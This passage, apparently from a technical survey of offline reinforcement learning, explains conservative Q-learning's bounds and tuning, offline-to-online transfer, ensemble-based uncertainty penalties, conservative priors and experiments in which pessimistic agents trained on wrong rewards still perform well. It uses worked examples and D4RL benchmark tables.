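The sum runs over all actions. The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. It is 5.13 for scores of 5 and 3, and 10.002 for scores of 10 and 4. Each action's share of the downward push equals its softmax probability, so scores of 5 and 3 receive 88% and 12% of it.

When a game has only a few joystick moves, a program can compute the sum exactly. For continuous actions, CQL estimates it from ten uniformly random actions and ten from the current policy, weighted to correct for how likely each was to be sampled. These weights become erratic when an action has many components. A variant that uses the previous policy as its reference avoids them. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, the variant scored 55.8 with human data, against 37.5 for the standard version, but it did worse on three walking datasets.

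The change takes about 20 lines of code on top of soft actor-critic (SAC), the online method that CQL extends.

### A bound on every action or on the average

Theorem 3.1 covers a simpler objective that pushes down on the policy's actions without pushing up on the recorded ones. With high probability, for every action in every state in the data,

learned Q ≤ true Q − α × (discounted sum of π/π_b) + (discounted sum of sampling errors)

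Both sums run over the policy's future path. The sampling error at each step shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records. If α is large enough for the first sum to outweigh the second, the method does not overestimate the value of any action.

Theorem 3.2 adds the upward push on recorded actions, and the lower bound then holds only for the policy's average value in each state. The penalty at each step is the chi-squared divergence. In the worked example, the first action ends up 0.75 too high, while the state's value is 2.25 too low. Without the upward push, the two actions would end up 0.25 and 4 too low, and the state's value would be 3.25 too low. The upward push therefore removes the guarantee for single actions but gives a tighter estimate of the policy's value, and the actions CQL may overrate are the ones most common in the data. Kumar and colleagues also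 prove that the upward push has to follow the data's distribution of actions, because with any other distribution CQL could overestimate the value of some policy.

In Theorem 3.2, the required α is inversely proportional to the divergence between the policy and the behavior policy. It grows without limit as the policy approaches the behavior policy, because the penalty shrinks to zero while the sampling error remains. The required α also falls with more data.

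Theorem 3.3 deals with a policy that changes along with the critic. Let π_Q be the distribution proportional to exp(Q), and suppose the actual next policy is within a distance ε of it. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. Leaving sampling error aside, the learned value is still a lower bound if

chi-squared divergence of π_Q from π_b ≥ ε × (largest value of π_Q/π_b)

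If π_Q is the policy in the worked example, the condition is 2.25 ≥ 4ε, so it holds for ε up to about 0.56. The theorem is why CQL trains its actor slowly, with a learning rate a tenth of the critic's.

### Actions that never appear

All of this assumes that the penalized actions appear in the data. To simplify the derivation, Kumar and colleagues assume that every action has a positive share of the records in each state. But the most important overestimates are for actions with no records, where the ratio π/π_b is undefined.

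The gap in the theory does no harm when the values are stored in a table. An action missing from the data has no Bellman error to counteract the loss, so the loss lowers its value without limit, or until it reaches a floor the programmer set. In a neural network, where all actions share the same weights, the outcome depends on whether the network can lower the value of the missing action without also lowering the value of the action in the data.

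CQL can fail in the earlier button example, where the data contain only waiting and every reward is 0. Suppose the policy always presses. If the network always scores pressing 0.5 above waiting, the two CQL terms add up to α × 0.5 whatever the weights are, so their gradient is zero and the value of waiting still climbs to 49.5. If the network scores pressing 5% above waiting, CQL subtracts 0.05α from the value of waiting at each update, while bootstrapping multiplies it by 1.0395. To stop the growth, α must exceed 0.79 if the value starts at 1, and 79 if it starts at 100. CQL pushes pressing below waiting only if the network can score the two actions separately. The policy then waits, and the value returns to 0.

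Real networks fall somewhere between these cases. Kumar and colleagues extend their bound to critics that are linear in known features, but this bound holds only on average over the states in the data, and α has to make up for any values the features cannot represent. For neural networks, they analyze a single training step with an approximation meant for extremely wide networks and leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

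The support for CQL's handling of unseen actions is therefore mostly experimental. On three Hopper datasets, the researchers compared the critic's average prediction with the return the policy actually earned:

| Hopper dataset | CQL | CQL without the upward push | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | +66 |
| Medium-replay | −11 | −23 | +1,399 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | +4 |

CQL's predictions were too low in all three cases, as expected from the theory, but much closer to the truth than those of the simpler version. The simpler version's extra pessimism also reduced its performance on the medium data, where its average return was 1,028, against 1,866 for the full method. Three datasets from one robot are a narrow test, and a method can overrate actions in particular states even when its average prediction is too low.

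### The 2020 results

The original benchmark results made CQL a standard baseline. The table compares its D4RL scores with the best score among behavioral cloning, unmodified SAC, BEAR and two versions of BRAC.

| Dataset | CQL | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium | 79.2 | 81.3 |
| Walker2d, random and expert mixed | 91.1 | 2.7 |
| Hopper, random and expert mixed | 110.5 | 11.1 |
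| Four-legged robot, medium maze ("play") | 61.2 | 0.0 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze ("play") | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, "cloned" data | 39.2 | 56.9 |

CQL roughly matched earlier methods on data from a single policy and far outperformed them on data from several policies mixed together. It was the only method to make any real progress in the larger mazes. On Atari it helped most when data were scarce. With 1% of an agent's training history, CQL scored 14,012 in Q*bert, compared with 384 for the better of two earlier methods. With 10% of the history, its lead was smaller, and it lost in two of the five games.

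These margins have not lasted. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list a cloning score of 70.9 for the Walker2d medium dataset, against 6.6 in the 2020 table. CQL's score changed much less, from 79.2 to 73.3. The dataset has the same name in both papers, but cloning is so simple a method that results this far apart make the early comparisons weak evidence of CQL's advantage over it. ReBRAC has since outperformed CQL in the mazes.

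### Choosing α

If α is too small, overestimates remain, and if it is too large, the policy stays close to the data. Kumar and colleagues often adjust α during training rather than fix it. They set a budget τ for the gap between the log-sum-exp and the recorded action's score, then raise α when the gap exceeds τ and lower it towards 0 when the gap is smaller. On one medium maze dataset, the success rate was 53% with this budget and 21% with α fixed at 5.

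But the budget τ also has to be chosen. With τ = 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and the critic's values fell as low as −1,000,000. With τ = 10, the values on several datasets of human demonstrations diverged above +1,000,000. A budget of 5 worked on those datasets. The researchers chose among these settings by looking at the critic's values for recorded actions, which requires no simulator. This check can detect diverging values, but it cannot determine which of several stable settings gives the best policy.

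Kim and Oh found that CQL's scores on Walker2d are highly sensitive to α, as others had found before. The best setting also depends on the makeup of the data. Zhang and colleagues mixed random and expert transitions for two walking robots, keeping the total at one million, and CQL performed worse as the random share rose from 50% to 90%.

One possible reason is that the chi-squared penalty in the basic objective depends on an action's share of the records in a state, not on the number of records. If half the records show the expert's action, a policy that always takes it receives a penalty of (1/0.5 − 1)α = α. If a tenth show it, the penalty is 9α, whether that tenth is ten records or ten thousand. A count-based penalty of the kind the theory of pessimism recommends would shrink as records accumulated. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant that divides by the count, but they do not use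 it in their main experiments.

### Milder penalties

Zhang and colleagues loosen the bound by strengthening the upward push. They multiply it by 1 + δ, where δ is the smaller of the state's chi-squared divergence and a chosen limit. With a limit of 1, the value of the state in the worked example falls by 1.25 instead of 2.25. Both of its actions gain the same amount, so their order doesn't change, but earlier actions that lead to this state become more attractive. The method also groups similar transitions and samples the rare groups more often, so that a few good episodes have more influence on training.

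Other methods change which values the penalty touches:

- MCQ (mildly conservative Q-learning) trains the value of an unseen action towards the best value among familiar actions, or slightly below it, instead of pushing it down indefinitely.
- CSVE lowers the values of states instead of the values of actions.
- EPQ applies the penalty only in states where the data cover too few actions.

Kim and Oh change the target instead, using a rule that Peng and Williams proposed for online learning in 1994. CQL normally takes one recorded reward and then trusts the critic's estimate. Peng's Q(λ) also uses the rewards that followed in the same episode. Working backwards from the end of a recorded stretch of five steps, it computes

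target = r + γ [ (1 − λ) × Q(s′, policy's action) + λ × (target at the next step) ]

Here λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary target. A higher λ reduces bootstrapping by replacing more of the critic's estimates with recorded rewards.

The drawback is a bias towards the behavior policy. On a fixed dataset, the critic converges to the value of a mixture that follows the behavior policy with weight λ and the learned policy with weight 1 − λ. In the worked example with λ = 0.5, the mixture takes each action half the time, and the penalty lowers its value by 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, half as much as before. Because the targets are already biased towards the data, a small α is enough.

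Kim and Oh prove that, sampling error aside, the mixture does at least as well as the behavior policy. Their bound on its distance from the best policy has one term that grows with λ and with the gap between the best policy and the behavior policy, and another that grows with α(1 − λ). A high λ therefore helps when the behavior policy is close to the best policy. The guarantees apply to the mixture, but the algorithm trains an actor that maximizes the critic directly.

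Their table of D4RL scores compares all these fixes except the one by Zhang and colleagues. Each score is a total over either the three walking robots or six maze datasets.

| Data | CQL | MCQ | CSVE | EPQ | CQL with Peng's Q(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, random | 30.5 | 77.3 | 59.1 | 73.4 | 91.5 |
| Walking, expert | 301.3 | 314.8 | 313.6 | 323.8 | 324.1 |
| Walking, all 15 datasets | 1,010.2 | 1,188.4 | 1,121.4 | 1,193.7 | 1,252.1 |
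| Mazes | 303.6 | 278.3 | not reported | 326.2 | 397.6 |

Milder pessimism doubles or triples the score on random data, where a good policy has to depart furthest from the recorded behavior, but adds less than 8% on expert data. The benefit is less consistent in the mazes, where MCQ does worse than CQL. The new method's lead over implicit Q-learning, which scores 378.0 in the mazes, is small. Kim and Oh reran some of the baselines and took other scores from earlier papers. They also warn that multi-step targets can hurt on low-quality data, in which case setting λ = 0 restores the ordinary CQL targets.

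### Taking the agent online

An agent trained offline can often keep learning from new experience, which should correct its remaining errors, but its performance often collapses first. The agent reaches states and tries actions that the offline data covered poorly, and the critic's errors there can mislead the actor before training corrects them.

Pessimism can make this worse. Suppose CQL rates a good recorded action at 5 when it is really worth 50. The agent goes online, tries a mediocre action worth 20, and the critic learns its value correctly. The actor then prefers the mediocre action until the critic relearns the value of the good one. Kim and Oh's results fit this account. When they trained agents with CQL and continued with ordinary SAC, a larger α led to a more severe drop.

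Cal-QL (Nakamoto et al., 2023) calibrates the value function during offline training and keeps regularizing the critic online. In Kim and Oh's comparison, it avoided the drop but then improved much more slowly than their agent, which continued training online with Peng's Q(λ) and no CQL penalty. Their agent either avoided the drop or recovered from it quickly.

de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, posed a harder test by discarding each method's offline safeguards and continuing with plain SAC. Under these conditions Cal-QL's performance dropped in three of four tasks, implicit Q-learning's in four of six and TD3+BC's in five of six. More data did not prevent it. In two environments they generated increasingly large datasets from a policy that succeeded 70% of the time. Even with enough data to learn an optimal policy offline, online training quickly undid what the agent had learned.

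De Lara and Shkurti propose a geometric explanation for the drop in performance when training moves online. They tested the policies on the straight line between the network weights at the end of offline training and the weights after online training. In a kitchen task and a door-opening task, the line for every earlier method crossed a region of low reward, and each of those methods also suffered a drop in training. In Hopper, three of the four methods improved steadily along the line, and the same three moved online without a drop. The match is suggestive, but training doesn't follow a straight line, as they acknowledge, and a low-reward region between two good policies could accompany the drop without causing it.

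Their remedy, SMAC (score-matched actor-critic), shapes the slope of the critic instead of its level. At the optimum of SAC's objective, the slope of the critic with respect to the action is proportional to the score of the policy, which is the slope of the logarithm of its probability density. SMAC trains the critic towards the same relation offline, using the score of the recorded actions. A diffusion model estimates that score, with a setting that favors actions from high-return episodes. The added loss is the average of

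‖ slope of Q(s, a) − k(s) × score of the data at (s, a) ‖²

where k(s) is a learned scale for each state. Half the actions in this average come from the policy and half are uniformly random. If the recorded actions in some state follow a bell curve around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score at an action of 0.5 is −(0.5 − 0.2)/0.01 = −30. With a positive scale, the critic then learns to slope steeply back towards 0.2, where an ordinary network might have kept rising past the edge of the data.

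SMAC moved to SAC with no drop in performance on any of the six tasks. de Lara and Shkurti also measured regret, the total shortfall from the best observed reward during online training, and rescaled it so that the lowest regret in each task is 0 and the highest is 1. SMAC averaged 0.03, compared with 0.45 for Cal-QL (or CQL where Cal-QL could not run), 0.47 for implicit Q-learning and 0.96 for TD3+BC. Its raw regret was 34% to 58% below that of the strongest baseline in four tasks, and it placed second in one of the other two and third in the other.

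Performance after SMAC still depends on the online method. When SMAC's agents continued training with TD3+BC, whose cloning term keeps their actions close to the old data, performance declined over time in two tasks. Offline training with SMAC also takes about twice as long as with Cal-QL, and smooth transfer still depends on the online batch size.

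## Penalizing uncertainty with ensembles

Behavior constraints penalize an action for its distance from the data, and conservative Q-learning (CQL) penalizes it for being rarer in the data than in the policy. Unlike either of these, an uncertainty penalty measures, at least in principle, how well the data determine the action's value, and it subtracts more when that value is less certain.

Uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world. If a delivery robot's shortcut fails one time in ten, the outcome of the next attempt is uncertain no matter how many attempts are in the log. An agent that maximizes its average return has no reason to avoid this randomness. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data. The estimated average return of the shortcut may be far off after two recorded attempts, but is very unlikely to be after two million. A penalty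 for epistemic uncertainty should therefore shrink as the data grow.

### What a constraint assumes

Buckman and colleagues showed that a behavior constraint is an uncertainty penalty with a trivial estimate of the uncertainty. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The uncertainty about a policy's value is at most the uncertainty about the behavior policy's value plus an amount for the actions on which the two policies differ. If nothing is known about those actions, the only safe choice is the largest possible error, which makes the second part

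total variation distance between the policies / (1 − γ)²

in each state the policy visits. The first part is the same for every policy, so it has no effect on the choice between them. What remains is a behavior constraint.

Assuming complete ignorance makes the penalty very large. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies the distance by 10,000, although no policy's return can exceed 100. Buckman and colleagues note that even a fraction 1 − γ of this penalty, here 1%, reduces the method to imitation.

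The penalty in a constrained method also does not shrink as data accumulates. Suppose doctors gave drug A, worth 0.5 on average, in 900,000 cases and drug B, worth 0.6, in 100,000. With an uncertainty penalty of 3/√n, where n is the number of cases, A scores 0.497 and B scores 0.591, so the agent prescribes B. With a penalty on distance from the doctors' policy, each percentage point of patients moved from A to B gains 0.001 and adds 0.01 to the distance, so any penalty above 0.1 per unit of distance keeps the agent prescribing A 90% of the time. The same would be true with a thousand times as many records in the same proportions, so constrained methods need not reach the best policy even with unlimited data.

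Buckman and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop concentrating on constraints, and expected good uncertainty estimates for neural networks to make them obsolete.

### Disagreement among critics

Researchers usually estimate a critic's uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of critics that start from different random weights and train on the same data. Training pulls their scores together only for recorded actions, so their scores for unfamiliar actions depend partly on their starting weights.

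Suppose five critics score two actions in the same state:

| | Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest | Average minus 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar action | 9.8, 10.1, 10.0, 9.9, 10.2 | 10.0 | 0.14 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| Unfamiliar action | 4, 18, 11, 15, 7 | 11.0 | 5.1 | 4 | 0.8 |

An agent that used only the second, third or fourth critic would take the unfamiliar action, and so would an agent that used the average. An agent that used the lowest score, or subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the average, would take the familiar action instead.

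*Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with ten networks trained on a simple prediction task using 60 points in a plane. The networks' disagreement rose smoothly with distance from the points.

### The lowest of many scores

The online method SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their scores. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) introduced SAC-N, which increases the number of critics to N and keeps the rest of SAC unchanged. Every critic trains towards the same target, which uses the lowest of the N scores for the next action. The actor also maximizes the lowest score.

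Taking the critics' lowest score amounts to penalizing uncertainty. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest is on average about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean with two critics, 1.6 with ten, 2.3 with 50 and 3.0 with 500. Adding critics therefore increases pessimism, but slowly.

On HalfCheetah's medium data with ten critics, the penalty was much larger for random actions than for recorded ones throughout training. Hopper needed far more critics:

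| Robot | Critics in SAC-N | Critics in EDAC |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 10 |
| Walker2d | 20 (100 on expert data) | 10 |
| Hopper | 200 to 500 | 50 |

An and colleagues traced the need for so many critics to the similarity of the critics' slopes. Critics that give a recorded action the same score can disagree about nearby actions only if their scores change at different rates as the action changes. Suppose five critics all score a recorded action at 10, and their slopes in some direction are 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2. Half a unit away in that direction, the lowest score is 11.9, so the actor moves there, whether or not the true value rises. If the slopes were −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the lowest score would be 8 and the actor would stay. An and colleagues prove that when all the slopes are nearly the same, the critics always barely disagree in some direction.

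Their second method, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), adds a term to the critics' loss that penalizes similar slopes at recorded actions. The term is the cosine similarity between each pair of slopes, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The critics can still give recorded actions the same scores. On Walker2d's expert data, pushing those scores apart directly instead gave returns of at most 511, compared with 5,236 for EDAC.

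Across 18 walking datasets, EDAC had an average score of 85.2 and SAC-N 84.5, compared with 73.7 for the EDAC paper's rerun of CQL and 49.9 for behavior cloning. EDAC also trained faster than CQL. ReBRAC, a well-tuned behavior constraint, averaged 81.2 on 18 walking datasets, so the ensembles' advantage over a good constraint is modest.

EDAC's extra term needs tuning. On Hopper's medium data, 50 critics scored 7.3 without it, 102.2 at a weight of 0.5 and 75.5 at a weight of 5. On Hopper's random data, every positive weight tested made the score worse. On a dataset of only 5,000 transitions, from human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, EDAC scored 52.1, cloning 25.8 and SAC-N 9.5. SAC-N's need for large ensembles remains a known weakness, and *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives EDAC's diversity term as the remedy.

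### Training on unfamiliar actions

Bai and colleagues' method, pessimistic bootstrapping (PBRL), penalizes disagreement explicitly. Each critic's target for a recorded transition is

r + γ [ its own score for the next action − c × standard deviation of all the critics' scores for that action ]

Bai and colleagues found this insufficient, because it affects only the targets for recorded actions, and the critics' scores for other actions can still be wrong. So PBRL also trains on actions that the current policy proposes in recorded states. The data contain no reward or next state for these actions, so they set the target to each critic's current score minus a multiple of the critics' disagreement, with a minimum of 0. In the five-critic example with a multiplier of 1, the unfamiliar action's scores would move towards 0, 12.9, 5.9, 9.9 and 1.9, while the familiar action's scores would each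 fall by only 0.14.

This penalty resembles CQL's downward push on values, but its size depends on how much the ensemble members disagree. An action that is missing from the log but close to recorded ones gets a small penalty, so the agent can still choose it. Bai and colleagues start with a large multiplier on the penalty for proposed actions and reduce it during training, because early estimates of both value and uncertainty are poor. They also prove that their procedure gives a valid measure of uncertainty in linear problems, the class for which Jin, Yang and Wang derived an explicit penalty.

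### Separate targets

SAC-N and EDAC train all their critics toward the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argue in *Why So Pessimistic?* that this common choice is a mistake and can even make the value estimates optimistic.

Lowering a network's output in one place can raise it in another. Suppose a critic fits a straight line through its targets for recorded actions at positions 0 and 2, and the policy prefers an unrecorded action at position 3. If pessimism lowers the target at 0 by 9 but doesn't change the target at 2, the line's value at 3 rises by 4.5. If the critics' disagreement at 3 is 1, subtracting it still leaves that action's value 3.5 higher than it would have been without pessimism.

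Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the general version for extremely wide networks. With a shared target, training computes a penalty at each step and then passes it backwards through the network's generalization, which can flip its sign. With independent targets, each critic passes back its own values, and the algorithm takes their standard deviation once at the end. Because a standard deviation is never negative, the penalty can't become a bonus. They also simulated 1,000 small random problems with linear critics, and in 221 of them the shared target produced a bonus for at least one action.

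MSG (model standard-deviation gradients) gives each critic a separate target and trains the actor to maximize the critics' average score minus *c* standard deviations, with *c* set to 4 or 8. It can also add a CQL-style term. The table gives scores for the four-legged robot in the large maze. Each MSG score is the best of eight settings tried in the simulator.

| Data | CQL | Implicit Q-learning | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
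|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Versions with a shared target failed completely in the medium and large mazes, although their code differs from MSG's by two lines. On the walking robots, a shared minimum with four critics did as well as MSG, but with 64 its performance dropped sharply on 7 of 12 datasets. An and colleagues, however, got excellent scores from shared targets with as many as 500 critics. They chose the number of critics separately for each robot, which may hide the problem, or the flaw may matter less on tasks that need little stitching.

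Keeping the critics independent slows training. Training with 64 separate critics ran at 11% of the speed of training with one. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights ran at up to 88% of that speed, but they failed in the mazes under most settings.

### Critics that agree on a wrong value

All these methods assume that disagreement among critics is high wherever error is high. Critics that give different scores for the same input can't all be right, so disagreement is evidence of error. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the critics are trained on the same data, usually with the same architecture and often with the same targets.

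Training critics on the same data is enough to make them share a mistake. If both recorded attempts at the delivery robot's shortcut succeeded, every critic overestimates its value. Training each critic on a different random resample of the log would not help, since no resample would include a failed attempt at the shortcut.

Shared targets hide errors that have grown through bootstrapping. Take the earlier example in which the data contain only waiting, every reward is 0 and the policy presses the button. Suppose five critics score pressing above waiting by 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. Each critic's scores settle where they match its targets:

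| | Scores for pressing | Standard deviation | Average minus 4 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent targets | 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 | 7.07 | 21.7 |
| Shared minimum target | 40.0, 40.05, 40.1, 40.15, 40.2 | 0.07 | 39.8 |

The true value is 0. With the shared target, the critics overestimate it by 40 and their estimates are almost identical. Independent targets have the advantage that disagreement grows along with the error, but a multiplier of 4 is still too small. Bringing the estimate down to 0 would take a multiplier above 7, because all five critics overestimate the value.

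Ensemble disagreement also depends on the architecture that the networks share. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested ensembles on a simple chain in which the policy always moves right and the data have a gap in the middle. With independent targets, the networks correctly disagreed widely about states from which the policy had to cross the gap, even states with plenty of data of their own, and disagreed little about states beyond it. But when the networks were widened from 32 units to 32,768 and trained on the same data, one standard way of scaling the weights made the disagreement nearly vanish, while another preserved it. Ghasemipour and colleagues accept that the spread reflects a belief shaped by the architecture and training procedure as well as the data, so a small spread does not by itself mean that the data are enough to determine the value.

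They also found that ensembles perform poorly on narrow datasets. An expert's log contains no bad actions for the critics to generalize from, and MSG needed its CQL-style term on such data. Penalties on learned models of the environment have a similar weakness. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, which reduced the penalties to zero. Values still exploded, because training never corrected the values of the states where the short simulated runs ended.

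### A low prior instead of a penalty

Valdettaro, Li and Faisal (2026), in *Conservative Value Priors*, obtain pessimism from a Bayesian prior that every action has a low value, without subtracting any measure of uncertainty. They update the prior on the data and choose the action with the highest posterior mean, the average value after the update. If the prior mean is 0 and the data show that a familiar action is worth 5, its posterior mean is close to 5, while an action without data stays near 0. With a prior mean of 8, the agent would choose the action without data.

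They prove that in a deterministic environment with finitely many states and actions, a sufficiently low and wide prior ranks every supported action above every unsupported one and brings the estimates for supported actions as close to the truth as desired. They call an action supported if the recorded transitions determine its value under the policy, which differs from the usual definition. The actions in a demonstration cut off halfway are unsupported, even though they all appear in the data, because the log doesn't include what they eventually lead to.

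For neural networks, the method adds one term to the critic's loss:

Bellman error + κ × average of (Q(s, a) − prior mean)²

The average is over actions that the policy proposes in recorded states, and a larger κ corresponds to a narrower prior. CQL pushes with constant force, whereas this term pulls towards a fixed level and stops there. It also works in a case where CQL fails, when the network always scores pressing the button 0.5 above waiting. The value of waiting then still climbs to 49.5 under CQL, but a pull towards 0 with κ = 0.1 stops it at about 4.

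This method requires choosing a prior instead of a multiplier. Valdettaro and colleagues suggest shifting all rewards so that the smallest is 0 and setting the prior mean to 0, or setting it to the value of doing nothing, which is also about 0 for the walking robots. They tuned κ for each dataset in the simulator. On HalfCheetah's medium data, too much regularization gradually lowered the score, while too little made training unstable. Their theory does not cover stochastic environments or continuous states, and the neural version, like ensembles, relies on the network to generalize sensibly between actions.

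### Learning how pessimistic to be

A fixed multiplier is hard to choose because the critics' errors change during training. *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) modifies PBRL in two ways. It uses a density model fitted to the data to exempt the most familiar of the policy's proposed actions from the penalty, and it adjusts both multipliers during training. Each multiplier's loss is the multiplier times the average gap between the critics' scores and their targets. For the proposed actions, that gap is by construction the multiplier times the disagreement, so the loss always pushes the multiplier down. In effect, the method learns a schedule for relaxing the penalty, whereas Bai and colleagues set one by hand.

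The table gives average scores on the same 15 walking datasets, next to the CQL score reported in the same paper.

| Method | Average score | CQL in the same paper |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-N | 82.5 | 70.2 |
| EDAC | 82.9 | 70.2 |
| PBRL | 75.0 | 66.7 |
| Dynamic uncertainty (Wang and colleagues) | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Conservative value prior | 76.9 | 67.3 |

Wang and colleagues did not include EDAC in their comparison, and their method leads it by only 1.6 points. The conservative prior scores lower than the large ensembles, but it doesn't need their extra critics.

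## How much of the success comes from correcting value errors

Pessimistic agents often beat behavior cloning, and the usual explanation is that pessimism stops the policy from exploiting the critic's errors. A benchmark score can't confirm this, because it only measures how the agent behaved in the simulator. An agent might score well because its value estimates were good, or because its penalty kept it close to behavior that was already good. Retraining the agent with useless rewards in the dataset helps distinguish these cases. The score should then drop sharply if it depends on learning which actions earn more reward.

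### Training on wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test on a large scale. They kept the states and actions of standard datasets and relabeled the rewards in three ways:

- "zero" set every reward to 0;
- "random" drew each reward uniformly between 0 and 1;
- "negative" reversed the sign of the true reward.

The experiments covered about 16,000 trained agents, counting the runs for tuning. The five algorithms were implicit Q-learning (IQL), conservative Q-learning (CQL), ATAC, PSPI and the decision transformer. ATAC and PSPI come with proofs that they are pessimistic. Both look for a critic that fits the recorded transitions reasonably well but gives the current policy a low value, and then improve the policy against that critic. The decision transformer has no pessimism built in. It is a sequence model that learns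 to predict each recorded action from the return that followed it, and at test time it receives a high return as input.

The table gives ATAC's normalized scores on six D4RL datasets, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
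| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

Hopper's true reward is a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. So the negated reward penalizes staying upright and moving forward. On the medium data, ATAC agents trained on the negated reward still stayed up for 998 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 541 for behavior-cloned agents, and they outscored ATAC agents trained on the true reward. On data from an untrained policy, ATAC agents stayed up for 79 steps with the true reward and 959 with the negated one.

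On expert data, the decision transformer and the two provably pessimistic algorithms reached expert level with every reward. The wrong rewards clearly hurt performance on Hopper's medium-replay data, which mix the behavior of many policies. They also hurt performance on HalfCheetah, where in most cases agents trained on them at best roughly matched behavior cloning. On the medium-expert data, ATAC did far worse than behavior cloning.

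CQL seems to have failed worst. Its score on Walker2d's medium data dropped from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with zero rewards and 1.2 with random ones. But Li and colleagues had also deleted the last transition of every fall in the wrong-reward runs on Hopper and Walker2d. Otherwise a robot could fall and still count as staying within the data, and negative rewards would make falling attractive because it ends the punishment. When they deleted the falls but kept the true reward, ATAC and PSPI scored about the same as before on most datasets, while CQL scored 2.1 on Walker2d's medium data, so the missing falls are enough to explain its collapse there. IQL scored 39.3 under the same conditions, worse than its 53.3 to 72.0 with the wrong rewards. Li and colleagues suspect that training becomes less stable when no episode ends. HalfCheetah never falls, so its data needed no such edit, and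 its losses are clearer evidence that rewards matter.

Li and colleagues also used the true reward for tuning. They chose the strength of the pessimism separately for each dataset and each kind of reward, by running trial policies in the simulator and measuring their true scores. Deleting the falls gave the agents some information about the task too, even though they trained without correct reward labels.

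Li and colleagues also found the effect in some of 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Each dataset held 10 episodes from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with heavy noise, and the tests used new goals. On a peg-insertion task, clones succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 83% to 92% with the wrong ones. In these tasks the random and negative rewards are never below 0 and a success ends the episode, so long failures collect more reward than quick successes. An agent that simply maximized these rewards would avoid succeeding. On the hand-insert task, however, ATAC's success rate fell from 80% with the true reward to 36% with zero rewards, and on bin-picking cloning beat ATAC even with the true reward, by 72% to 41%.

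Shin, Dragan and Brown provide some independent support. They had already seen a form of weighted cloning do well on D4RL's walking datasets with random or zero rewards, which Li and colleagues learned after submitting their own paper. Shin's team conjectured that the algorithms were in effect imitating on expert data, but did not explain the results on poorer data.

### The survival instinct

Li and colleagues attribute these results to what they call a survival instinct. A sufficiently pessimistic agent favors policies that stay within the data's support over the long run, whatever the rewards are.

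One example is a grid world with a key, worth +1, and lava, worth −1. Episodes in the data end as soon as the agent touches the lava, and otherwise run until a time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. A policy trained to imitate this data fails. Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm that Jin and colleagues analyzed, reaches the key and learns the same policy from all three wrong rewards.

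The delivery robot shows how this works. Suppose it plans 30 steps ahead, and pessimism values every step beyond the log at −1, the lowest possible reward. The log contains three kinds of episode:

- some robots dock after 10 steps and can stay there, with a true reward of 0.3 for each of the remaining 20 steps;
- some wander for 20 steps without reward until the recording times out;
- some fall down the stairs at step 5, for a reward of −1, and staff end the recording.

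Without discounting, the robot's estimates for the three courses are as follows.

| Rewards in the log | Docking | Wandering | Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 6 | −10 | −26 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | −25 |
| Random (0.5 on average) | 15 | 0 | −22.5 |
| Negative | −6 | −10 | −24 |

With strong enough pessimism, docking always ranks first, because it is the only course that never runs past the end of the log. If the robot valued steps the log doesn't cover at only −0.2, the negative rewards would put wandering first at −2, the stairs second at −4 and docking last at −6.

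Cloning gives no such protection. Every action on the way to the stairs appears in the log, so a clone takes those actions about as often as the recorded robots did. As with behavior constraints, actions from the log can still lead to states outside it.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem. Let c(s, a) be 1 if the pair lies outside the support and 0 if it lies inside. The algorithm then comes close to the policy that achieves

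the highest return by the recorded rewards, subject to (expected discounted sum of c) ≤ 0

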